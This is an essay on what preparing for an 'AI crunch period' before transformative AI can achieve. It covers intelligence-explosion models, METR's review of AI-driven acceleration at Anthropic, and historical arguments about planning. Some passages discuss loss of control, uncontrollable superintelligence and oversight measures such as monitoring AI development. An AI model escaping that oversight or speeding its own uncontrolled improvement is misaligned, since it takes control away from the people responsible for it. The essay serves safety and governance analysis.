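# What advance preparation for an AI crunch period can realistically achieve

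## What an AI crunch period is and what preparing for it means

An AI crunch period is the months, or at most a few years, just before transformative AI, when AI systems speed up AI research and decisions about them become urgent. Transformative AI is AI that could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect a crunch period want to know what companies, governments and researchers can usefully do beforehand, even though nobody knows when it would start, how long it would last or which problem would come first. Others, including many economists, doubt that it will come.

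People who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend, began discussing how to prepare in 2021. Some of them thought nobody could tell years in advance which alignment research would prove useful, because nobody knew what the dangerous systems would look like. Near the end, they thought, researchers would be able to test methods on systems built much like the ones they needed to align. If they were right, most of the alignment work would get done in the last few years or even months. People usually took this to mean that the main value of present research would be in making the later research possible. It also raised the broader question of what else would help the people doing that later work. Participants called the last stretch "final crunch time" because others already used "crunch time" for the whole century.

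Their answers concerned what would make a few hundred researchers effective. First, alignment researchers need to work at the cutting edge, in positions where their results can go into the systems that companies deploy. They should also learn in advance whatever they would otherwise have to study during the crunch, such as machine learning and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and perhaps computer security or geopolitics. Better research methods would help, particularly noticing early when a line of work leads nowhere. New AI research tools might arrive every month or faster, so researchers could practise taking up unfamiliar tools, and a few people might do this full time. Researchers would also need to stay steady enough to face a frightening situation and still make hard choices sanely, which includes resting enough when the stakes tempt everyone to work without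 pause.

All this was brainstorming, and nobody offered evidence that any of it would work. Two suggestions from the same exchange still look useful, though. One was to hold drills, in which a team spends a day or a week acting as if a developer had just announced a breakthrough. The other was to settle beforehand who declares that the crunch has begun, and on what signs, because people may otherwise spend much of the period arguing about that.

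### Why the period might be short

The expectation that a crunch period would be short rests on a feedback loop described in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Once AI systems do AI research as well as human experts, a developer can employ as many researchers as its computers can run. Those researchers build better systems, which form a larger or more able workforce. New chips require years of factory building, but a software improvement can be used in the research almost at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That is enough to do the work of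 twenty million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as present ones.

Whether the loop accelerates or peters out depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. Call the quality of AI software A and the effective amount of research labour E. Chan and colleagues use a standard form from the economics of innovation:

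dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress, and β how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. Under full automation, labour grows in proportion to software quality, A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI give average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, then after about seventeen months progress is ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year takes five weeks.

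On the same figures, the first three doublings take ten and a half of the seventeen months, and by then progress is only a little more than twice as fast as today. People living through it could see a moderate speed-up for most of a year and then have hardly any time left to prepare.

The estimate is uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval for r includes values below 1, at which the loop fades. The data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more hardware. Experiments need computing power too, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more, however good the researchers are. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed, and conclude only that the loop is possible.

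The length of the period matters as much as its likelihood. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the default path from automated AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence might take about twelve months. She hopes society could use the new AI labour in that time to protect itself. For this to work, people would have to notice the window as it approached, it would have to last at least six months or so, and the AI systems would have to be good at more than AI research. If a system went from ordinary to vastly superhuman within days, nobody could respond. Mainstream economists, as she describes them, expect AI only to sustain growth of roughly 2 per cent, because electricity, television and computers did not raise growth above that rate over a century. Cotra leans towards the faster view. When her interviewer, Rob Wiblin,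 remarked that the two camps had not converged, she answered that they had not had much dialogue so far and could have more.

### Where AI progress stood in late 2026

By autumn 2026, the early part of the loop was visible inside companies. Anthropic reported, in figures that Chan and colleagues cite, that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of its research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August.

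In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, followed with an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Either they overestimate the help, or most of it doesn't lead to faster model improvement, and humans still direct the work. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

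It seems well supported that some acceleration is under way, but the estimated doubling is much less certain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmark tasks mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

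Forecasters and developers placed the crunch period anywhere from 2027 to the 2030s. The Indian Express reported in November 2026 that OpenAI aimed to have an AI researcher able to advance the field by March 2028. In September, Chan and colleagues had cited tentative extrapolations in which AI would complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. After METR's report, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, was likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median at about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post that collects these reactions, Zvi Mowshowitz put the odds of the same event in 2027 at somewhat below even and thought some people were overreacting. Cotra, in her earlier interview, expected AI that beats the best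 human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. On 30 November, the British government's AI Security Institute called the pace of progress uncertain in its *Technical primer* and gave reasons why it could slow down as well as speed up. These forecasts refer to different milestones, and the largest revisions rest mainly on the METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

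Mowshowitz concludes from this that, whichever forecast is right, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or would not help if the crucial events come later.

### What preparation can leave behind

Much of what people do to prepare will be gone by the time the crunch period arrives. The rest will survive as documents, stocks of physical or legal resources, skills, relationships, or decisions made in advance.

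Documents are the most familiar kind of preparation. Chan and colleagues urge policymakers to write and maintain an emergency response plan for a loss of control over an AI system. Such a plan is easy to produce and copy, but it has no effect until the right official reads it. Stocks, by contrast, are useful even to people who had no part in preparing them. Cotra's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is protective equipment against an engineered pathogen, because building up a supply takes a long time however capable AI is by then. A law that already lets a regulator inspect an AI developer belongs in the same category, because the regulator can use it during the crunch and legislatures may need years to pass one.

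Preparation can build skills and relationships, but an institution loses them when the people who have them change jobs. War games that simulate an intelligence explosion give officials some practice at making quick decisions with poor information. If two governments regularly tell each other about AI incidents, their staff learn whom to call and how much to trust the answer.

Deciding in advance means trying to commit someone to act later. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor all of its own AI development. In August 2026 the company said that its models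 had not reached the threshold. In November Cotra, who had since joined METR, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Deciding early saves time only if people can later agree that the moment has come, a difficulty that the 2021 discussion foresaw.

One activity can produce several of these things at once. A war game may produce a report, give participants practice, introduce some of them to each other and lead to a promise to change a rule. Judging it by the report alone would miss most of what it did.

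Judging whether preparation works means asking what will exist or happen in the crunch period that otherwise would not have, and what the preparation uses up or puts at risk, rather than counting such products. METR's visit to Anthropic shows how hard this can be to judge even for a recent case. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. As a result, the public had an independent estimate in November, and several forecasters changed their minds within days. Nobody outside the company can say whether Anthropic would have let METR in anyway, a few months later and under more pressure. The visit took time from METR's team and Anthropic's staff, and it carried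 some risk of showing competitors how to go faster, which was one of McCandlish's reasons for the redactions.

By assumption, a crunch period includes a great deal of capable AI labour. If an AI system could draft a contingency plan in an hour in 2028, writing it in 2026 achieves little unless the people who write it learn something from doing so. A vaccine stockpile is different because vaccines take time to manufacture. The hours spent on preparation could often have gone into present safety research, and a bad plan may also do harm.

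People who have thought about preparation disagree about what this comparison would show. Some hold that any plan for the crunch period will be obsolete, ignored or overwhelmed by the time anyone needs it. Others think that planning helps even when the plan fails, because the planners gain knowledge, habits and contacts that they can use in a crisis they did not foresee. A third view is that preparation creates false confidence and leaves people worse off than if they had known they were unprepared.

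## The view that plans will be obsolete, ignored or overwhelmed

Someone who expects written contingency plans for the crunch period to fail may mean that the plans will no longer fit the situation, that the people in charge won't use them, or that events will move too fast for anyone to carry them out. These problems can occur separately. For example, the people in charge might ignore a plan that fits the situation well, or everyone might follow a plan that is still too slow.

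### Why plans go out of date

The best-known statement that plans don't last comes from Helmuth von Moltke, who as chief of the general staff directed Prussia's wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. People usually quote him as saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. His own sentence, from the 1871 essay "On Strategy", is narrower. In the translation on the quotation site WIST, he writes that a plan can be relied on only as far as the first clash with the enemy's main force. Whoever wins, a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what follows, and the commander has to decide afresh. He thought only a layman would believe that a campaign simply carries out a plan worked out in every detail beforehand.

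Moltke did plan in great detail what came before battle. His *The Franco-German War of 1870-71* describes marching and rail orders that fixed each division's day and hour of departure and even the stations where the men would eat. When war came, the king only had to sign. The Prussians could plan this far ahead because they controlled their own trains, whereas the course of the campaign depended on what the French did.

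In the 1990s the management scholar Henry Mintzberg made a broader case against the strategic planning that large companies had taken up since the 1960s. He argued that planners made three false assumptions. The first was that they could predetermine the future, which requires the world to stay the same while they write the plan and then to develop as they forecast. The second was that they could work apart from daily operations, although the reports they relied on arrived late and left out much of what staff on the spot knew. The third was that a formal procedure could produce a strategy. A procedure can break a chosen goal into steps, but it doesn't supply the new ideas that a new situation requires.

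Forecasters disagree by years about when the crunch period will start, most people who write plans for it cannot see the AI systems that companies use internally, and there is no earlier case to base a procedure on.

### What changed for AI governance in early 2025

Lintz (2025) made a similar argument about AI governance in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, an essay posted in January 2025 on two forums popular with people who work on AI safety. Lintz argued that seven developments of the preceding months had together made many existing governance strategies obsolete, and probably some technical ones. The developments were shorter forecasts of the time left before human-level AI, Donald Trump's return to the presidency, a method of getting better answers by running models for longer, the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, enormous spending on data centres, a possible trend towards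 companies keeping their best models for internal use, and the near absence of AI catastrophe from mainstream news.

*The Game Board has been Flipped* argues that each strategy rested on an assumption that had just failed. Many people in AI governance had expected politics to continue as usual, or had counted on another Democratic administration because it seemed more likely to regulate AI. Others assumed that the United States was about two years ahead of China and could use the lead to slow down and work on safety. After DeepSeek, Lintz put the lead at three to twelve months. Anything that needed several years of work, such as the strictest security against the theft of models, now deserved much less weight. Rules that applied only when a company released a model would not cover the models it used internally.

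Nearly two years later, some of this had held up well. Forecasts did get shorter, although nobody yet knows whether the new ones are right. The warning about internal use was sound, given how much of Anthropic's own research AI was doing by August 2026. Lintz also expected rules on reporting and whistleblowing to become more important. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law, focus on transparency, including whistleblower protection.

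Other claims did badly. Lintz thought OpenAI's spending on computing power might give it a decisive advantage, and saw this as some reason to doubt that Anthropic was a true competitor. Cotra later described the leading few companies as within about a month of each other, and in 2026 much of the clearest evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from Anthropic. Lintz also guessed that the new, more expensive way of running models might leave a company with tens or hundreds of thousands of automated researchers, not millions. Chan and colleagues' lowest estimate for OpenAI is two million, although Lintz could still be right if expert-level systems cost far more to run. The silence in the news didn't last either, and by November 2026 general newspapers were explaining METR's assessment of Anthropic.

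Commenters disputed some of the claims in *The Game Board has been Flipped* from the start. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research replied that models anyone could download had come closer to the best ones over the past year or two, and that researchers inside AI companies were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside. METR's visit to Anthropic gives some support to both sides, because outsiders did get in, but much of what they saw stayed secret. Lintz also thought that work with the European Union had become less promising, since Trump was unlikely to copy European rules. Another commenter replied that European regulation now mattered more, because it might be all there was if the United States would not regulate AI.

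The episode supports the claim that detailed expectations about AI go out of date quickly, since several of Lintz's own did so within two years. It is weaker evidence against preparing at all. Lintz proposed other kinds of preparation: explaining the risks to the public, getting to know people in the new administration, and building organisations that could quickly take up new AI tools. The last depends very little on who is president or which company leads. Lintz also listed the strategies that events had damaged but didn't count those that were unharmed, so we can't tell from the essay what share of the earlier work was lost.

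### Why the people in charge may not use the plan

Even if a plan still fits the situation, someone with the power to act must choose to follow it. In the crunch period, that person may be a newly appointed official or chief executive who had no part in writing the plan and has no duty to read it.

The military writer Spenser Wilkinson, in *The Brain of an Army*, saw the same difficulty in a proposal to reform the British army. In 1890 a royal commission recommended appointing a new officer to plan the country's defence in peacetime and advise a civilian minister. This officer would not command the army, so the government would still have to pick a commander when war was near. If it picked somebody else, Wilkinson objected, no general with any self-respect would stake his reputation and the nation's fate on a plan that he had not been consulted on and that it was too late to change. The objection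 holds even if the plan is excellent, because the commander will be blamed for a defeat, doesn't have time to check the planner's assumptions, and may reasonably trust his own judgement more.

Moltke, who had read the book in proof, took a similar view in a letter of 20 January 1890 that Wilkinson prints. He wrote that a general staff must know in peacetime who its future commander will be, stay in touch with him and win his confidence, or its position becomes untenable. By that standard, a think tank that sends a finished crunch-period plan to a ministry has left out the most important step. Even a planner who has won an official's confidence may find someone else in the post a year later.

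The people who write a plan may not follow it either. Several AI developers say that, as their systems improve, they will use them more and more to make the next generation safe. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if this fails, the most likely reason is that the companies never make the switch on a large scale. In these statements, they don't specify what share of AI labour would go to safety, and when the time comes each company will be under great pressure to stay ahead of its competitors. As an illustration, she suggested that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might have only 100 of them working on safety. This could happen without bad faith, because a company that means what it says in 2026 may find in 2028 that following through requires a greater sacrifice than it expected.

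Some people in AI safety go further and argue that good measures are already known and that companies lack the time or appetite to adopt them. If so, more plans would add little. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, says that whether states use commitments drafted in advance still depends on the context and political will at the time, but that having them ready lets states act quickly in an emergency, such as one involving AI-enabled biological weapons. A prepared text can save some weeks of drafting, but only if a government is willing. How much that helps depends on how often governments become willing while there is still time to act, and in a crunch period such moments might be short.

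### When events outrun the procedure

Even if a plan fits the situation and someone wants to follow it, carrying it out takes time. Cotra's hope of redirecting AI labour to protective work, for example, fails if the window is much shorter than six months.

Even with a longer window, institutions whose procedures take a fixed amount of time could fall behind as AI progress accelerates. By Chan and colleagues' figures, a three-month decision started at the outset would take two-thirds of the time software quality needs to double for the first time. If an institution started fourteen months in, software quality would double more than three times before the decision was made, and the facts the institution started with would be badly out of date.

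Cotra described how this might go at her employer, Open Philanthropy, which has considered having billions of dollars ready to buy AI labour for protective work in the crunch period. A grant there usually started with a fairly junior employee, who persuaded a manager, who persuaded someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. Nobody would let a junior employee start a billion-dollar purchase, and she did not know what process should replace this one. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine the people in charge dithering for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm, and she found this entirely plausible. Even a prompt decision might not be enough, because the leading company might keep its best models to itself or computing power might have become too expensive.

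People could also have a long warning that they can't use. Cotra imagined AI systems that are brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else. For six months, everyone might know that a crunch had begun but still have no AI able to help with, say, defence against engineered diseases. One of these narrow systems might then find a new training method that leads almost at once to general superintelligence.

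The argument is strongest against plans that start only after the alarm. It is much weaker against work that people finish beforehand, and several of Cotra's suggestions move the difficult step earlier. Companies could steadily raise the share of their AI labour that goes to safety, so that they need no sudden reorganisation at the end. They could publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release a product, so that outsiders notice acceleration sooner. A funder could buy computer chips now and rent them out until it needs them, or hold shares that rise with the price of computing.

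Governments and companies could also try to lengthen the window. If clear signs of an intelligence explosion appeared, Cotra would want the transition to take at least ten times as long as the year she expects by default. But slowing down is a large decision that slow institutions would have to make in time, so it would work only if they had settled much of it in advance.

### What a failed plan does not prove

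None of the three arguments shows that planning is wasted effort, because it produces more than the plan itself. Moltke's campaign plans changed after the first great battle, but his trained staff was there to make new ones. In the letter to Wilkinson he wrote that nobody can improvise a general staff when war breaks out, and that it must be at work long before, in close contact with the troops. Mintzberg also saw a role for company planners. He thought they could supply managers with analysis and turn the strategy managers had chosen into practical steps.

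To show that preparation is useless, a sceptic would need to compare people who planned with similar people who did not, and find that the planners coped no better. Evidence that plans often fail is not enough, because the people without plans may have done worse. The comparison would also have to account for other uses of the time spent planning, since staff who learned something useful from writing an obsolete plan might have learned more from another exercise.

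Each of the three arguments also implies a prediction that could turn out wrong. If plans for AI go out of date as fast as Lintz's essay suggests, few governance proposals from 2022 should still make sense. The claim that leaders ignore plans would be weaker if newly appointed officials had used their predecessors' plans in a crisis and acted sooner than officials who had none. There would be less reason to fear being overwhelmed if acceleration stayed moderate for several years, or if drills showed that companies and ministries could make a large decision within days. Such a drill costs little and would be informative even if it ended without a decision, because an organisation that can't agree within a month on how to respond to an imaginary breakthrough is unlikely to manage it during a real one, when delay costs money and nobody is sure whether the breakthrough is genuine.

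## The view that planning is worth doing even if the plan fails

People who expect a plan to fail can still think planning is worthwhile. President Dwight Eisenhower gave the best-known version of this argument in remarks that the Eisenhower Library dates to 14 November 1957. He was speaking at a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of business executives and other civilians who had agreed to take government posts in a national emergency. The chemistry blog Chemjobber (2015) reprints the passage at length in *Quote of the day from Ike*.

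Eisenhower said that plans are worthless but planning is everything. An emergency is by definition unexpected, he said, so it will not happen the way anyone planned, and the first thing to do is throw out the plans and start again. But people who haven't been planning "can't start to work, intelligently at least". Planning keeps people deeply familiar with a problem they may one day have to solve.

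He illustrated this with a story about the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Before the United States entered the First World War, students there did their exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine, then part of Germany, and the Champagne region of France. Some reformers thought this silly and brought in maps of places where they thought the American army might fight, such as Leavenworth and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. About two years later the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

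The story supports only half of Eisenhower's argument. The reformers made a sensible forecast that quickly turned out wrong, but he didn't say how officers trained on the Pennsylvania maps did in France. If they did as well as the older officers, the skill of moving an army across a map carried over to new ground, as he wanted his audience to believe. If they did worse, it mattered which place they had prepared for.

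His definition of an emergency is also too strong. A town on a flood plain expects floods and is unsure only of when they will come and how high the water will rise, so a large part of its plan may still work. The crunch period falls between the flood and a complete surprise, because those who prepare for it expect it but don't know when it will start or which problem will come first.

Eisenhower said he had heard the saying long ago in the Army. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020) includes a 1950 letter in which he credited "a very successful soldier" with a similar remark about peacetime plans. In 1877 a war correspondent for the London *Daily News* had already written the sceptical half of the saying, that plans are worthless once the fighting begins because everything then depends on the inspiration of the moment. Winston Churchill came closer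 to the whole saying when he wrote in a memoir that the best generals arrive at the results of planning without being tied to plans. WIST also records a later version by Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice-president, in which plans are "useless" and planning "indispensable".

Some planners dislike the saying. The blogger who reposted Quote Investigator's history of it had spent many years in military and city planning, and called the saying catchy but inaccurate. American officers write contingency plans for almost every conflict they can think of, test them in exercises with allies and other parts of government, and refine them afterwards. They start from those plans as a crisis approaches. By the blogger's account, American forces fought both major wars in Iraq well on this basis, but the occupation went terribly because the planning, the execution or both were badly flawed. Timothy Riecker,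 who writes about emergency management, makes a similar complaint in *The Value of a Plan*. He agrees that people should first meet at the planning table, not during the response. He has seen plenty of worthless plans, but he doesn't think all plans are worthless.

These objections are fair, but Eisenhower's argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration. It requires only that planning produce something useful even when the plan turns out to be wrong.

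### Planning as a continuing process

Sociologists who study disasters came to a similar view by watching what towns did. In the late 1960s the US government's civil defence office had almost no systematic evidence of how well local communities prepared for large emergencies, so it commissioned studies from the Disaster Research Center, then at Ohio State University. The center's founders included Russell Dynes and E. L. Quarantelli. The researchers looked at police and fire departments, hospitals, the Red Cross, the news media and other organisations, and at how they worked together.

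The center published *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (1972) while this work was going on. *Guiding Principles of Emergency Planning* (2018), a later text for emergency managers, cites Dynes and his colleagues for the idea that preparedness is best thought of as a continuing process. People analyse what might happen, develop plans, and build individual and team skills through training, drills, exercises and critiques. Some communities do this formally, with a responsible office and a budget, while in others nobody is clearly responsible and many agencies share a little money. The result may be written or unwritten.

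If planning is a process, a town with no written plan can be better prepared than a town with a long one. A town can get a written plan without anyone there doing any planning. For example, a newly appointed planner may paste together other towns' plans, change the names and send the result to a superior to sign, hardly leaving the office.

Dynes and Quarantelli's version is more moderate than Eisenhower's because nobody has to discard the plan. People try it in a drill, discover that the hospital's emergency number is out of date or that two agencies both expect to be in charge, and correct it. This process also costs more than writing a document, because it never ends.

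Disaster research also doesn't support the claim that planning is everything. *Research Based Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, another of the center's papers, starts from the premise that every community does some planning and managing, so what matters is whether it does them well. Its criteria draw on about forty years of field research. Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, asked how far such standards apply in developing countries. A ministry that met every month to discuss AI emergencies but never invited anyone with the authority to shut down a data centre would be planning continuously but badly.

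Floods and fires recur, so a town can compare its planning with real events, or at least with other towns' experience. There may be only one crunch period, so people preparing for it would have to learn from drills and smaller AI incidents, which may resemble it less than one flood resembles another.

### What later AI will be worst placed to do

Eisenhower and the disaster researchers assumed that people would do most of the work once an emergency began. In a crunch period AI systems could do much of it, and Cotra expects them to understand the situation far better than anyone does now. She therefore suggested to 80,000 Hours that people ask what those systems will be comparatively worst at and do that in advance. Even if later AI can do everything better than people can today, work done now is most valuable on tasks where AI's advantage will be smallest or that can't be hurried.

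She expects the advantage to be uneven because developers can train AI most easily on tasks where success shows quickly. AI is so good at coding partly because a program either runs or it doesn't. Someone can read and approve a policy paper within minutes, so AI should become good at writing policy papers that readers like. Training a system to manage thousands of people and robots through a year-long project is much harder, because nobody finds out for a long time whether it did well. Wiblin imagined an AI that designs the perfect device against a biological weapon and tells people to make ten billion of them, but is no help in manufacturing them.

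Physical infrastructure is therefore her leading example. Besides stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, she mentioned a colleague at Open Philanthropy who wants to expand capacity to detect new pathogens, develop medical countermeasures quickly, and manufacture protective equipment and clean rooms. Better AI would speed up some of this, but factories take time to build, and the AI might become dangerous before it becomes good at building them.

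Getting people used to an idea also takes years. Cotra's example is a treaty between the United States and China under which AI would progress somewhat more slowly and both countries would use a great deal of computing power to solve the problems it creates. Today's advocates needn't settle the details, since later AI could help work out which terms would benefit both countries and how to enforce them. But the idea has to be familiar enough that somebody thinks to ask AI for that help. People from both countries would still have to meet, decide and ratify the treaty at human speed.

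Government adoption of AI is on her list because many small rules make it harder for governments than for companies to use the technology. She said that if this continues, the companies will have fast cars and their regulators will have horses and buggies. She also suggested that organisations working on AI safety, defences or moral philosophy have a team watching for when AI becomes useful in their own work.

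This list may not last. By definition, AI in a crunch period is good at AI research, and Cotra hopes that people will use this ability to make systems better at biodefence or moral philosophy. If that works, some of the work people do now because they expect AI to be bad at it will have been unnecessary. It seems less likely to remove the need for buildings or for governments to agree. Early publicity can also backfire, since a proposal that has been familiar for years may have organised opponents, though an unfamiliar one might get no hearing at all.

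### Preparing to spend money quickly

Cotra applied the same thinking to her own employer, Open Philanthropy. Its chain of approvals suits ordinary grants but would be too slow for a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour. More than 80 per cent of its grant money paid for human work, and she thought most of it might need to pay for AI within a few years.

She wanted the organisation to begin by repeatedly testing how much of its own and its grantees' work AI could do. It could also track grants that pay for AI separately and check each year whether their share was growing fast enough. A funder that expects the crunch period in six years, for instance, should be able to see whether it is on course to spend much of its money on computing by then.

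These habits matter because a funder may not feel that the moment has come. If AI had already taken over much of Open Philanthropy's work, its staff would know from experience how useful AI was, and they would have a much larger workforce to handle the spending. Cotra worried more about an uneven outcome, in which AI is superb at mathematics and some kinds of manufacturing but still makes bad mistakes in grantmaking. The staff would then have to approve an enormous purchase with little first-hand evidence that it would work. A funder could decide beforehand who may approve such a purchase, what evidence is enough, and how much money it is willing to lose on a false alarm.

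Cotra herself once acted quickly without such preparation. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants its foundation had promised them, or feared they would. Open Philanthropy issued an emergency call for proposals. Cotra had worked there for six years without leading a grant, and she made about fifty grants in roughly six weeks.

So an organisation with slow procedures can sometimes improvise. Cotra had spent years researching AI and already had views on the technical work she was funding, which fits Eisenhower's claim that familiarity with a problem helps when the emergency is a surprise. But she had gained that familiarity through ordinary research, not by planning for the collapse of another funder. Moving quickly also meant she couldn't look into any proposal very deeply. And making fifty grants to researchers differs from making a single billion-dollar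 purchase, where one mistake could waste most of the money.

Afterwards she tried the opposite approach, working out in detail what a good test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would look like before inviting applications. This led to $25 million in grants. She acknowledged the objection that she could have funded twice as much, across ten areas, by putting much less effort into each grant. Funders who have thought hard about a question often remain uncertain and spread their bets anyway. In her experience, though, the preparation still changes the details of the decisions, and it let her help researchers improve their proposals. This is close to what Eisenhower said about planning, but it is her personal judgement, and she gave no comparison to support it.

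### Consulting outsiders before companies close themselves off

Outside help with planning may be available only early. A company can now show its plans for the crunch period to independent researchers, officials and critics, who may notice mistakes its own staff missed. Later it may be unwilling to share its plans, because its secrets will be more valuable and it will have less time.

Cotra expects AI development to be fairly open at the start of the crunch period, because the leading companies are close together and each has to sell access to its models for revenue. This may change once AI speeds up its own improvement. If several companies grow along the same curve, with rates that rise from 2 to 4 to 8 per cent as they grow, the first to reach each rate pulls away from the others. At a constant 2 per cent, their relative sizes would stay the same. A company with a large lead could afford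 to give up some sales and keep its best systems to itself.

Security has the same effect, because measures against theft usually reduce the number of people with access. METR could still get access to Anthropic in 2026, but a company that waits another year to ask for outside criticism may have to choose between breaking its own security rules and going without it.

Early consultation has limits, since the company can revise its plan in private afterwards. A standing arrangement for outside access or reporting would last longer. Cotra would prefer companies to publish the important information, because a government office with ten or even fifty people would struggle to interpret it quickly and persuade others to listen. Publication would let technical experts who now doubt the danger examine the data, and she thinks people would take an alarm much more seriously if a prominent sceptic changed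 his mind. Companies resist publishing some of it, for competitive reasons and because it can be embarrassing.

### What people could get without planning

Advocates of planning say it provides four things: knowledge, relationships, shared mental models (a team's common understanding of its task and its members' roles), and goods with long lead times. People can get some of each in other ways, so only what planning adds should count as its benefit.

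Most knowledge of a subject comes from working on it, as Cotra's did. Planning answers questions that daily work seldom raises, such as who has the authority to order a data centre to shut down on a Sunday and whether the staff would obey. General knowledge is also the easiest of the four for later AI to supply, because a capable system could brief a minister within minutes. The minister would still need to know enough to judge the briefing.

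Relationships form at conferences, in shared jobs and among friends. Cotra said that people working on AI safety around San Francisco learn what may be coming because they know staff at the AI companies. But rumours from parties there don't influence governments in Washington, London or Brussels as much as official information does. Planning is most useful where it introduces people whose ordinary work would never bring them together, such as a health official and the person who allocates computing power at an AI company. Researchers can study past disasters to check whether such contacts change how a crisis ends.

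Colleagues who work together every day develop a shared mental model without any special exercise. The response to an AI emergency would probably involve people from several companies and government departments who have never worked together. They would have to develop a shared model through planning or drills, and a plan that a consultant wrote alone would not give them one. Psychologists have run experiments on whether planning together helps a team when its situation changes.

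Buying goods with long lead times hardly requires a planning exercise, since one official with a budget can order masks. But the official needs a fairly good forecast, and this is where Cotra's argument differs most from Eisenhower's. Eisenhower's officers could throw away their plan and keep their skill, but masks bought for an engineered virus are no use if the first disaster is a cyberattack on the power grid. Long lead times are a reason to start early, but they don't help the official choose what to buy. The safest purchases have several uses, such as masks that would also help in an ordinary pandemic.

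## The view that preparation creates false confidence

A plan that fails can do more harm than no plan if people took a risk because they trusted it. It may mislead outsiders, such as regulators and the public, or the planners themselves. Even a safeguard that works can leave a community worse off if people respond by taking larger risks.

A useless plan that nobody believes wastes only the time spent writing it. It does further harm only if people believe it and act differently as a result, for instance if a regulator relies on it to allow something they would have stopped given an honest account of the danger. The claim that preparation does harm by creating false confidence is therefore hard to prove, because it depends on what people would have done without the plan.

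### Plans that reassure outsiders

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied how companies and government agencies prepare for catastrophes. He used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that have no chance of working but serve the organisation and the public as symbols of control. One case he examined was the oil companies' plans for cleaning up spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, written before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. Alyeska, a consortium whose owners included Exxon and BP, was mainly responsible for the immediate response, according to *Organizational Foresight*, a field report from that summer. Clarke found the companies' accepted strategies unrealistic.

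The people who write such plans needn't be lying. In an interview with the environmental magazine Grist (2010), Clarke said that crews can recover much of a fairly small oil spill on an enclosed waterway, because the oil stays still, but that nobody has managed it on the open ocean. Admitting this would give a company's opponents a political opportunity, and it would be just as awkward for a regulator. After Clarke presented this argument at a conference of regulators and industry people, a man quietly told him that he agreed, but that people in the business had to pretend otherwise.

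Clarke spoke three weeks after an explosion killed eleven people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil then flowed from BP's well for nearly three months. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) began with a 116-page "quick guide" where supervisors could look up whom to notify, which forms to complete and how to estimate a slick's volume from its size and colour. Much of this was probably useful for an ordinary spill.

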